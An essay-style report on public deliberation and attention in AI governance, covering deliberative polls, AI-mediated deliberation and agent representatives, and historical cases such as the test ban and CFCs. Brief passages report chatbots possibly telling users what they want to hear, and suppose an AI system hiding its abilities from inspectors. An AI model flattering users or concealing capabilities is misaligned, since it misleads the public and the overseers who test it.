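Cass Sunstein, who had written about cascades of public fear with Timur Kuran, also described a "law of group polarisation". When people discuss a question, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view that most of them held at the start. One reason is that they mostly hear arguments for that view. In a group that already favours a ban, for example, a member who arrived with two arguments for it may leave with six, and none against. Another reason is that people want the group's approval, and may express a stronger opinion once they see which way the others lean.

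In 2005 Sunstein and two colleagues tested this in Colorado. Residents of Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, met in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in the anonymous answers they gave afterwards. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another.

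Fishkin's polls often show the opposite of what Sunstein's law predicts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reanalysed four of the Stanford lab's largest American polls, which covered taxes, voting, energy and Meta's chatbots. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by only 0.31 points, and individual opinions became slightly less spread out.

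The two sets of results are compatible, as Sunstein recognised, because the groups differed so much. His Colorado groups were like-minded and had no balanced briefing. Fishkin mixes people with different politics, gives them arguments for both sides and lets them answer privately without reaching a group decision. A citizen who talks about AI with friends, or in an online group of people who share her politics, is much more like Sunstein's participants. The Stanford polls are therefore good evidence that people of different parties can move closer together in favourable conditions, but poor evidence that a national debate about AI would have that effect.

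Hewitt and colleagues add that deliberation reduces division on complicated policies more reliably than on symbolic questions tied to people's identities. This is another reason to hold deliberations about AI before the parties turn the issue into a test of loyalty. But a narrower gap doesn't mean people are closer to the truth. If Democrats correctly think a safety test is unreliable and Republicans wrongly trust it, a compromise moves Democrats further from the truth.

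### Information, discussion and what lasts

When opinions shift in a deliberative poll, the cause could be the briefing, the experts or the conversation among participants. *California Considers*, a Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab poll of more than 700 Californians, used two control groups, one that watched the video briefing and one that did not. If support for a proposal rose by ten points among participants, six points among people who only watched the video and one point in the other control group, the video would account for about five points of the rise and the rest of the process for about four.

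The answer affects whether a society could afford to repeat the results on a large scale. Anyone can put a good video online, but small groups with fair moderation and access to experts are expensive. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two experiments that separate parts of the process. In one, run during a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut (Farrar and colleagues, 2010), half of the participants first discussed an airport expansion and half first discussed a plan for towns to share tax revenue. Formal discussion had a large effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, but only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, a well-known local dispute. A weekend of discussion may therefore change fewer minds about AI if it becomes as familiar a dispute as the airport was.

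People from different parties agree on some AI questions even without discussing them. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland shows survey respondents arguments for and against a policy before asking for their view. In the summer of 2025, it surveyed 1,202 American adults. Respondents found the argument that regulation could harm innovation somewhat convincing, but majorities of both parties still supported five proposals before Congress to regulate AI.

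A later survey by the same programme covered a closely contested congressional district in Colorado. Colorado Politics' *New survey finds Colorado voters in the 8th Congressional District back more* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans there wanted new AI programs to pass a government-designed test before release. Smaller majorities, 71% and 72%, thought the government should be allowed to audit programs already in use. A full deliberation might only confirm these answers, or it might reveal disagreement that the survey did not show, because people who want a government test may differ about what it should measure and how long a company should have to wait for the result.

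Researchers have also checked whether the effects of deliberation last. At America in One Room in 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a weekend discussing five national issues. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that participants' voting intentions still differed significantly from the control group's about a year later. This is stronger evidence than a survey on the last afternoon, when people are tired and may want to please the organizers. But it mostly concerns how deliberation affected people as voters. Someone might follow politics more closely for a year and still forget most of the briefing on taxes. With AI, the briefing could be out of date within a year, so a lasting opinion would not always be an advantage.

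People who weren't invited learn nothing from the experience unless they hear about it. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests that journalists and campaigners could spread the participants' reasons as well as their conclusions. A busy voter could then use the result in the way Lippmann recommended, as an outward sign of which side deserves support. If 200 people like her stopped trusting a company's safety claims after questioning its engineers, she has learned something useful without reading the technical evidence. But she has to trust the organisers, and a company that disliked the result would give her reasons not to.

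### Using AI to include more people

Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between three democratic aims: including as many people as possible, giving everyone equal influence, and having them think the issue through. An election gives millions of people equal influence but doesn't require them to think the issue through. A deliberative poll gives a few hundred people equal influence and time to think, but excludes everyone else. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI could make structured discussion possible for tens of thousands of people at a time, but warns that the benefits depend on conditions outside the technology.

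Speed matters as well as size. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how American doctors, patients and the public helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Medical practitioners and patient groups praised the result, but according to the paper, the process took 20 years. A process that took as long for AI would produce rules for systems that had been out of use for a decade or more.

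The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2024, was an early attempt to do better. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement through argument. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph about a question, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote. A language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predicted rankings like ranked votes in an election. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system tries again.

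People endorsed these statements, which took seconds to write, more than statements by human mediators, which took minutes. The groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to how many people held them, but the revised ones tended to give the minority extra weight. This could be a defect if a group wants strict proportionality, as it might when deciding how to share a budget, but not necessarily if it is looking for terms that everybody can live with.

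The machine looks for statements that people will accept, whether or not they are true. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that a polite chatbot must be safe, even an ideal mediator of this kind could give them a well-written statement of that false belief. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could also help to supply trustworthy information. That would again raise the question of who writes the briefing, and outsiders would find the briefings harder to check because each participant might receive a different one.

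### A chatbot instead of a discussion group

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a conversation with a chatbot has the same effect as a deliberative poll. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and used 65 policy proposals from the four Stanford polls. Three quarters of the participants discussed some of the proposals with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest, a control group, talked to a chatbot about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

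About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions moved in the same direction as in the earlier polls, and the travel conversations had no such effect. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants enjoyed talking to some much more than others.

But the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls, hardly changed, growing by 0.03 points. Individual opinions became slightly more spread out, by about 0.1 points, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a stranger with opposing politics to tell users what they want to hear, but they could not confirm this. If chatbots do this, it would explain the pattern, since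 a chatbot that agreed with everyone could move a Democrat one way and a Republican the other.

The resemblance in average opinions is weaker evidence than it seems that ten minutes with a chatbot could replace a weekend's deliberation. Such a replacement would make mass deliberation almost free, but chatbots and briefing papers probably draw on many of the same expert arguments, so they could move people in the same direction even where those arguments are wrong. Six of the twelve topics were also about how chatbots should behave, and a company's chatbot is a poor choice as the only adviser on rules for that company. Talking to a chatbot also can't give participants the knowledge that people they disagree with have listened to them, which some may value most.

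Fulay and colleagues tried to preserve some of this human contact. In their system, an AI interviewer asks people about their lives and opinions, and other participants can listen to the recordings. In an experiment with 181 people, everyone faced decisions that went against their stated preferences on subjects such as the minimum wage. Those who explored the other participants' views and experiences thought the decisions more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they weren't consistently more willing to talk to people they disagreed with. A government could use this method, like any other that makes a defeat easier to accept, to make a bad decision more popular.

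### Agents that deliberate on people's behalf

A further step is to let an AI system attend the discussion in a citizen's place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that interview a person, argue for that person's views with other agents and help write a policy. The researchers see two main advantages. An agent could take part in far more discussions than its owner has time for. It could also consider confidential information that a company or government would not show to the public, such as details of a dangerous capability.

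The second advantage also makes it hard for citizens to check their agents' votes. Suppose a citizen's agent reads a secret report and votes to release an AI system that she had wanted to stop. The report may have justified the change, or the company that runs the agent may have influenced the vote, and she cannot find out which. The arrangement could reduce the attention hazard of a public debate, but it would require the kind of trust that public debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

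In their first experiment, Anthis and colleagues asked simulated citizens to write rules for large groups of AI agents working together. The simulated citizens agreed almost at once, readily accepting vague principles much as political parties endorse "safe AI". The researchers therefore gave them a fixed budget to divide among four priorities, and disagreements appeared.

They measured each person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched that person's own. If someone wanted to divide the money 40–30–20–10 and the group chose 25–25–25–25, the match is 80%, because 20% of the money would have to move to turn one budget into the other. Across nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Agents that spoke later also did better. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 achieved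 the most for the people it represented and Mistral Large the least.

These results pose a serious problem for political equality. In a deliberative poll, a good moderator can stop a talkative lawyer from dominating the group. With agents, the lawyer may regain that advantage by instructing one skilfully or paying for a better model. Organisers could give everyone the same model and limit the length of messages, but citizens would then depend on whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions.

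Anthis and colleagues then tested the process with 746 real people. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they liked being represented by an agent better than giving their opinions to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. The agents closed 68% of the gap in reported satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in fairness. People who took part directly were talking to four AI agents, so the study didn't compare representation by an agent with a discussion among people. Participants also changed their views more when they took part themselves, so an agent can represent someone's opinion without giving that person much chance to improve it.

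The experiment is unusual in asking about AI safety priorities. The researchers had to discard 53 of the simulated discussions, fewer than 1% of the total, because the AI models refused to talk about biological research. This is an unexpected obstacle to discussing catastrophic risks in this way, since such refusals would be much more common in a public debate about engineered viruses than in one about privacy.

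### What officials do with the answers

Good deliberation affects decisions only if somebody with power takes notice, and events can easily overtake it, as they did in Colorado. The law that the Stanford participants discussed in October 2025 had not yet taken effect, because legislators could not agree on how to balance consumer protection against innovation. In March 2026 a working group appointed by the governor, which included the state's technology trade association, agreed on a replacement, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations on implementing state’s first-of-its-kind 2024 artificial intelligence* (2026). The legislature passed a narrower law that year, which gives people a right to correct their data and to ask for human review of important decisions that go against them. Some of the citizens' conclusions about the old law, however good, now apply to rules that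 no longer exist.

Most governments consult the public on AI more simply, by inviting comments from anyone interested. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations. The United States asked about AI models whose weights anyone can download, Colombia about a plan for the ethical use of AI, and Australia about responsible AI in general. The rates per million people below use approximate populations.

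| Country | Submissions | Per million people | Share from individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 510 | 19 | 36% of those published |
| United States | 326 | 1 | 74% |
| Colombia | 73 | 1.4 | about 1% |

More than half of the Colombian responses came from academics. All three governments published some background material, but none advertised its consultation widely or made an effective effort to give people the information they needed to comment. Aaronson and Moreno also looked for evidence that officials had used the comments, and concluded that the officials had not been responsive.

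That conclusion may be a little too strong, because an official can learn from a comment without saying so in public. Influence is also hard to prove when a decision matches the comments. Anonymous contributors to the American consultation strongly favoured open AI systems, and the government later recommended against restricting them for the time being. Officials may have listened to those contributors, or to the companies and universities that wanted the same thing, or they may have reached the same view on their own. Citizens cannot tell which unless the government publishes its reasons for accepting or rejecting the main proposals.

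Officials also have a fair excuse for giving open consultations little weight, because a few hundred people who happened to hear about one don't represent a country, and an organised group can easily outnumber everyone else. That excuse doesn't apply to a well-run mini-public, but governments have ignored those too. France's president promised in 2019 to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter", and his government later weakened or dropped many of them. Ireland instead held referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion after citizens' bodies recommended change, and voters approved both. A referendum is harder to arrange for AI rules that may need revising every year, but a legislature could commit in advance to a recorded vote on each recommendation.

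Companies have even more freedom to ignore what they hear. A firm that pays for a deliberation about its chatbot can adopt the popular suggestions and drop the expensive ones. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* argues that voluntary experiments are therefore not enough, and that public deliberation should become a regular part of how societies govern technology. At a minimum, a company could publish the full results and what it intends to do about each one, so that participants could check a year later whether it had followed through.

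Some campaigners want a citizens' track in the United Nations talks on AI, so that ordinary people from many countries would deliberate alongside the diplomats. This would answer one objection to national mini-publics, that a dangerous AI system could harm people who had no say in building it. If organisers allotted 200 seats in such an assembly by population, about 36 would go to Indians, 35 to Chinese citizens and 8 to Americans. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, so those two governments would need to carry out much of what the assembly recommended, but they would have no obligation to do so. Chinese participants might also not feel free to criticise their government's plans.

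## Do governments manage risks better when the public is paying attention?

A government can shelve a citizens' assembly's report with little backlash if few voters have heard of it. Ignoring the public should be harder when more voters are paying attention, and people who want more public concern about AI often rely on this assumption. But comparing well-known problems with obscure ones doesn't show the effect of attention, because a serious problem attracts both news coverage and government action. Politicians also brief journalists about things they already plan to do. Researchers have therefore looked for cases in which attention rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the problem's seriousness.

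### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the same day that a boy shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television news covered the shooting at length and ignored the storm, and the US government sent no relief. A similar storm had hit India about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered that one, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

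Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this pair of storms was typical. They studied 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. The US disaster relief office responded to 19% of them. To measure competing news, they used the dates of the Olympic Games and the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three items, neither of which affects how much harm a disaster abroad does. Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one at another time to have the same chance of relief.

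News coverage hardly affects whether relief goes to the largest disasters, which get it anyway, or to the smallest, which go without it even when covered. For disasters that reach the news only when little else is happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, though the true figure could be as low as 20. Across all disasters, the average effect is probably no more than 16 points.

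The networks also covered some kinds of disaster much more readily than others. According to Eisensee and Strömberg's model, a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires attracted much more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. The danger from AI might also attract little coverage if it grew gradually over many software releases.

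But the relief office responded to 30% of droughts, while the networks covered fewer than 5%. Its staff could evidently recognise a slow disaster without pressure from viewers, as defenders of expert judgement would expect.

### Legislators in the local paper

American newspapers sell wherever people live and shop, so their markets often don't match congressional districts. A paper covers a representative heavily if nearly all its readers live in that representative's district, but only lightly if its readers are spread across ten districts. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg (2010) used this largely accidental variation to study how coverage affects voters and politicians.

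Snyder and Strömberg's 2008 working paper estimates the difference between a district that matches its newspapers' markets perfectly and one that doesn't match them at all. With a perfect match, a typical paper published about 50 more articles a year about the representative, and voters were 28 percentage points more likely to be able to name a candidate. These voters knew no more than others about their senators, so they probably weren't just more interested in politics. Their representatives testified at about 1.5 more congressional hearings per two-year term, and the gap between how Democratic and Republican representatives voted was about a quarter smaller. Federal spending in the district was about 10% higher, or roughly $270 more per person per year.

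Most districts are between these extremes, so actual differences are smaller. The spending result is also less certain than the others. When Snyder and Strömberg compared the same counties before and after boundary changes, the effect fell to between 3% and 5%, and they could not clearly distinguish it from zero.

Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, applied the same method to 98 state legislative chambers from 2000 to 2022. He reports the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in how well districts match newspaper markets, which is a more realistic difference. Legislators in the better-matched districts sponsored about two more bills and missed about 3.0% of votes instead of 3.3%. Candidates also gained more by being moderate. But the electoral advantage of already holding office rose from about 4 percentage points to 5, so coverage can also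 make a legislator harder to remove.

Both studies are good evidence that politicians work harder when local journalists write about them, but weaker evidence that they make better decisions about risk, because much of the extra work goes into winning benefits for their own voters. Jack Brooks, a well-covered Texas congressman, testified 14 times in 1994, often to ask for public works in a district with six major ports. A local newspaper still asked, "where's the pork?" A law that made AI safer would protect every district, so a representative who spent a year on it would have no special local benefit to show readers.

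### Votes for relief, none for preparation

Governments can spend money before a disaster, on levees and training, or afterwards, on helping victims. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined which kind of spending wins votes, using data on federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results for 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county and adjusted for national trends, rather than simply comparing places that flood with places that don't.

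The president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person. Spending on preparation had no detectable effect on the vote, but Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. With their margin of error, the long-run figure could be anywhere from about $3 to $27, which is a good return even at the low end. The next dollar would probably prevent less damage than the average one, since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

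They also estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. On those figures, a president with $27 million could gain 1,000 votes by spending it on relief, or could spend it on preparation and prevent about $400 million of damage but gain no votes. The federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation.

Healy and Malhotra's other results only partly support the explanation that voters notice a relief payment but can't see the flood that a levee prevented. Their study also had no measure of news coverage. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops. They gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris, even though it is easy to see, and large preparation projects won no more votes than small ones. Perhaps people mainly reward governments for giving them money. Almost no preparation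 spending went to individuals, so the data don't show whether voters would have rewarded it if it had.

Public criticism can also make the imbalance worse. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had shifted its focus towards relief partly because critics of its response to a 1989 California earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had concentrated on failures to help victims. For every dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on preparation in the three years before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election, even counting grants to fire departments that were mostly for terrorism preparedness.

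Giving unelected officials more control wouldn't necessarily remove politics from these decisions. In *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, Farkas and Kim (2025) found that FEMA staff's decisions after floods depended partly on how closely a county was aligned with the president. The insulated civil servants Breyer proposes would need protection from the president as well as from public alarm.

### Quiet politics

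Public attention helps more clearly when a government has to stand up to an industry. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a company is bought against its managers' wishes, and thousands of people can lose their jobs. Yet the public rarely follows the rules, so parties and legislatures mostly leave them alone. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes him as saying that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

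Business wins quiet disputes partly because officials need its expertise. Governments often refer technical questions to committees, and the affected companies supply many of the members. In one Dutch case, a committee dominated by managers left companies' defences against takeovers in place. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, this was what the managers most wanted, so the committee's apparent failure served their interests.

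A law requiring safety tests for AI systems could follow the same course. Newspapers would cover the vote, but probably not the meetings where a committee decided what counts as passing. If the companies' engineers were the only people at those meetings who understood the tests, they could weaken the law without anyone voting to change it. A few journalists and legislators who could explain the choice of tests to voters would make this harder.

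Culpepper's evidence comes from case studies, so it can't isolate the effect of attention as precisely as the Olympics evidence can. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), he also describes how business can win public fights. Swiss business associations lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, but they helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by persuading newspapers and voters that it would kill small firms. Other interests can use quiet politics too, as Danish trade unions have in private negotiations that benefited them.

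Public anger doesn't necessarily fall on the companies that do the most harm. After the financial crisis, Hungary's government heavily taxed foreign banks, which were unpopular, while continuing to make deals with German car manufacturers. A government under pressure over AI might similarly punish an unpopular chatbot company but ignore a little-known supplier of more dangerous systems.

### After the alarm

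Anthony Downs, whose theory of rational ignorance explains why voters don't study politics, also described why their attention doesn't last. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he divided what he called the issue-attention cycle into five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but most people take no interest.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people assume that the government can solve the problem quickly.
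3. They learn that a solution would cost a lot of money or require them to give something up.
4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue attracts their attention.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments created for it often survive.

Downs expected this cycle mainly where a problem hurts a minority, results from arrangements that benefit many other people, and no longer provides exciting news. Many of AI's present harms fit that description. A campaign to slow AI development could reach the third stage when voters learn that a slowdown might also delay new medicines.

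New Orleans shows how the cycle can affect prevention. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, the federal government began a larger programme of flood defences, due to finish in 1978. It later postponed completion to 1991 and then 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller than the gap between these figures.

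Fading interest also gives businesses another chance to influence policy with little public scrutiny. A company can accept a strict law while the public is alarmed, then ask for exceptions two years later, when only specialists are paying attention. Campaigners have more to gain from a permanent inspectorate with its own budget than from a promise to review the subject, because the inspectorate can keep working after public interest fades.

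### Doing too much

In a 2012 article, the political scientist Moshe Maor defined policy overreaction as policy whose costs to society exceed its benefits. Sudden disasters make overreaction more likely, because politicians want to show that they are acting even when no one yet knows what would work. Availability cascades, in which talk about a danger makes it seem more likely, can add to the pressure to act.

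Public alarm after the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the United States to adopt both cheap, effective aviation security measures and very expensive ones, though the response is often cited as an example of overreaction. In a 2008 cost-benefit study, Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 for each life saved, while armed air marshals cost about $180 million. These figures rely on assumptions about how many attacks each measure prevented, which nobody can observe. This also makes it hard to identify overreaction and to reward successful prevention.

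A government's response to a disaster may depend on which proposals are ready. Thomas Birkland found in *After Disaster* (1997) that Congress discussed prevention more after earthquakes than after hurricanes, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to promote it. People worried about AI could likewise draft and test an inspection system before an accident leads politicians to look for legislation to pass.

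### From floods to dangers without a precedent

All these studies concern attention. Learning a representative's name from the newspaper or seeing an earthquake on television doesn't amount to shared public understanding. People who understood how a levee works might reward the politicians who built it, even if people who had merely heard of flooding did not. So the findings are better evidence about the effects of nightly news coverage of AI than about the effects of most voters understanding it.

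Eisensee and Strömberg's study may apply fairly well to AI in one respect. Most people would learn about a dangerous test result in an AI laboratory only from the news, and most Americans learn about foreign disasters only that way too. Coverage should matter less for harms that people can see for themselves, such as a data centre's effect on the local water supply, so votes about data centres are a poor guide to how the public would treat more distant risks.

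Healy and Malhotra's result is more worrying for an unprecedented danger. Voters gave no credit for preparing for floods and storms, even though these happen often and there are good records of the damage. For a catastrophe that has never happened, officials can't even point to an earlier one that their precautions would have reduced. Neglecting prevention would also do far more harm, because relief can make up for some of the damage after a flood but would be impossible after human extinction.

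Still, voters have paid for prevention after seeing a disaster elsewhere. In January 2005, experts described the levees in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. The measure won even in Los Angeles and Orange Counties, which most of the spending would not protect. Supporters reminded voters of Katrina on the ballot.

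Californians could learn from Katrina because a broken levee does much the same damage in California as in Louisiana. An AI accident might be a less useful warning. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, voters might demand better medical chatbots, but those would do little about a system that could hide its abilities from inspectors. Voters would learn more about that larger danger from an accident in which a system did hide its abilities but caused only limited harm.

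### Testing whether attention can reward prevention

Researchers could combine Eisensee and Strömberg's method with Healy and Malhotra's data by comparing storms of similar strength, some that dominated the national news and some that shared it with a major trial or the Olympics. If attention encourages prevention, counties elsewhere on the coast should spend more on flood defences after the well-covered storms. If spending rose only in the county the storm hit, the cause might be the damage rather than the news.

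They would also have to check where the money went. Engineers could rank possible projects by expected benefit before the storm season, so that news coverage couldn't influence the ranking. Attention would have improved decisions if it led counties to build the highest-ranked projects, but would have produced overreaction if they built whatever looked most impressive on television. A follow-up ten years later would show whether the counties had maintained the defences after people lost interest.

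Testing whether voters can learn to reward prevention would need a separate experiment. Before an election, researchers could send randomly chosen neighbourhoods an independent estimate of the damage the last storm would have caused without the local levee, and send others the same information about storms without mentioning the levee. If officials who had paid for the levee won a larger share of the vote in the first group, that would show that explaining a benefit voters hadn't seen had won those officials votes.

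A similar experiment for AI could use faults that inspectors found before a system's release. Some voters would read only that a regulator had delayed the system by three months. Others would also read what the fault was and what it could have done. If the second group supported the regulator more, but only when the fault was serious, that would suggest that voters who understand a risk can reward prevention even without a disaster.

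## What happened when earlier technologies were debated in public

Researchers can send letters about levees to randomly chosen neighbourhoods, but they cannot randomly choose which technologies a society debates in public. The nearest substitute for such an experiment is history. Governments have made decisions about several dangerous or unfamiliar technologies during public debate, and about at least one in secret. The same four questions apply to each case: what the public understood, who decided, what public pressure changed, and how the decision looks now.

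### A decision made in secret

In June 1945 Americans did not know that their government was building an atomic bomb, so they had no opinion about using it. In deciding whether to use it, President Truman relied mainly on a small committee under Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, tried to influence the decision with a report. They argued that the Soviet Union could build its own bomb within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent an arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They also doubted that Americans would approve of their country using the bomb first if the public understood its effects.

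A few days later, four senior physicists told Stimson's committee that they could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The Franck report's forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the two countries never agreed on international control. But a public debate might not have changed the decision. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombing, although they knew little about radiation and had just heard that the war was ending. Restraint might not have prevented the arms race either. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway doubted that greater American openness would have stopped Stalin from wanting a bomb. Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project, while American voters and most members of Congress knew nothing about it.

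### Baby teeth and the test ban

During the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tested hundreds of nuclear weapons in the open air. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* explains how fallout from Nevada reached children in St. Louis. The wind carried it east, rain washed it onto pastures, and cows passed it on in their milk. The fallout contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs as if it were calcium.

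A group of local scientists and citizens asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and collected more than 250,000. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the results suggested that the teeth of children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 as those of children born in 1950. Parents could understand this without knowing nuclear physics. But a fifty-fold rise from a very low level doesn't show how many children will become ill, so people learned more about their exposure than their risk.

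In 1963 the American, Soviet and British governments agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the tooth survey with persuading President Kennedy to sign. According to History News Network's more cautious account, Kennedy was already seeking a treaty, but the uproar over children clearly influenced him. This account is more convincing, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had given Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a strong separate reason to reduce tension. The survey probably did more to win support for the treaty at home than to persuade Kennedy. He spoke of children "with cancer in their bones" when he announced the treaty, and one of the survey's founders presented the results to the Senate.

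The treaty worked as a public health measure. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, Harold Blumenthal, who supervised the laboratory, later estimated that if testing had continued at its 1962 rate through 1965, one-year-olds in St. Louis would have absorbed 100 times as much strontium-90 as before.

The treaty ended the fallout but achieved much less as arms control. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, though the later ones were all underground. Ending the fallout removed the harm that had made parents care about nuclear testing, and the St. Louis campaigners turned to other environmental problems. Governments did not finish negotiating a ban on all tests until 1996.

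### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. That November an environmental group asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC sprays immediately. It cited a prediction that ozone would fall by 10% within 15 years if CFC use continued at the same rate, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). The commission rejected the request by three votes to two in July 1975.

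Some companies and shoppers acted before the regulators did. The manufacturer SC Johnson had announced in June that it had stopped using the gases, although an industry executive urged it to wait for more research instead of acting on "emotion". It labeled its cans as containing none of the gases "claimed to harm the ozone layer", so it evidently expected the public's worry to affect sales. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) reports that CFC releases from aerosols fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before the American ban on most CFC sprays began in October 1978.

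Boycotts don't fully explain this fall, because manufacturers had other propellants and simple pumps available. But these substitutes also meant that the public needed to understand very little. A shopper who knew only that some sprays damaged a protective layer in the sky could choose a different can and give up almost nothing.

Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to replace than spray cans. These and other non-aerosol uses produced about 40% of American CFC emissions, and the government postponed a decision on them. Resources for the Future's *Spray Cans and Ozone Depletion* notes that most other countries had not banned CFC sprays. Public interest faded, as in Downs's issue-attention cycle, and world production of CFCs eventually began to rise again.

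In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), attributes American support for the treaty largely to a government calculation that the benefits to Americans far exceeded the costs. On his account, public pressure produced the aerosol ban but was only one influence on the more important treaty. Few dispute the treaty's effectiveness, and in 2013 Molina told National Geographic that it was working.

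### The nuclear freeze and a television film

In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal for a "freeze" became a mass movement. As many as a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and most states that held referendums on a freeze that autumn voted for it. Voters understood that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but the slogan did little to help them judge how each side would check that the other was complying. In polls, support for a freeze fell when the question mentioned that the Soviet Union might cheat.

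In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. With an audience that large, people who feared nuclear war could know that others feared it too. Trippenbach and colleagues say the film affected public opinion and policy. They think it succeeded where warnings about extinction from AI have not because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

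There is little evidence that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed policy. Surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in opinions about arms policy. President Reagan, who saw the film in advance, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast. A year later he won 49 states against an opponent who supported a nuclear weapons freeze.

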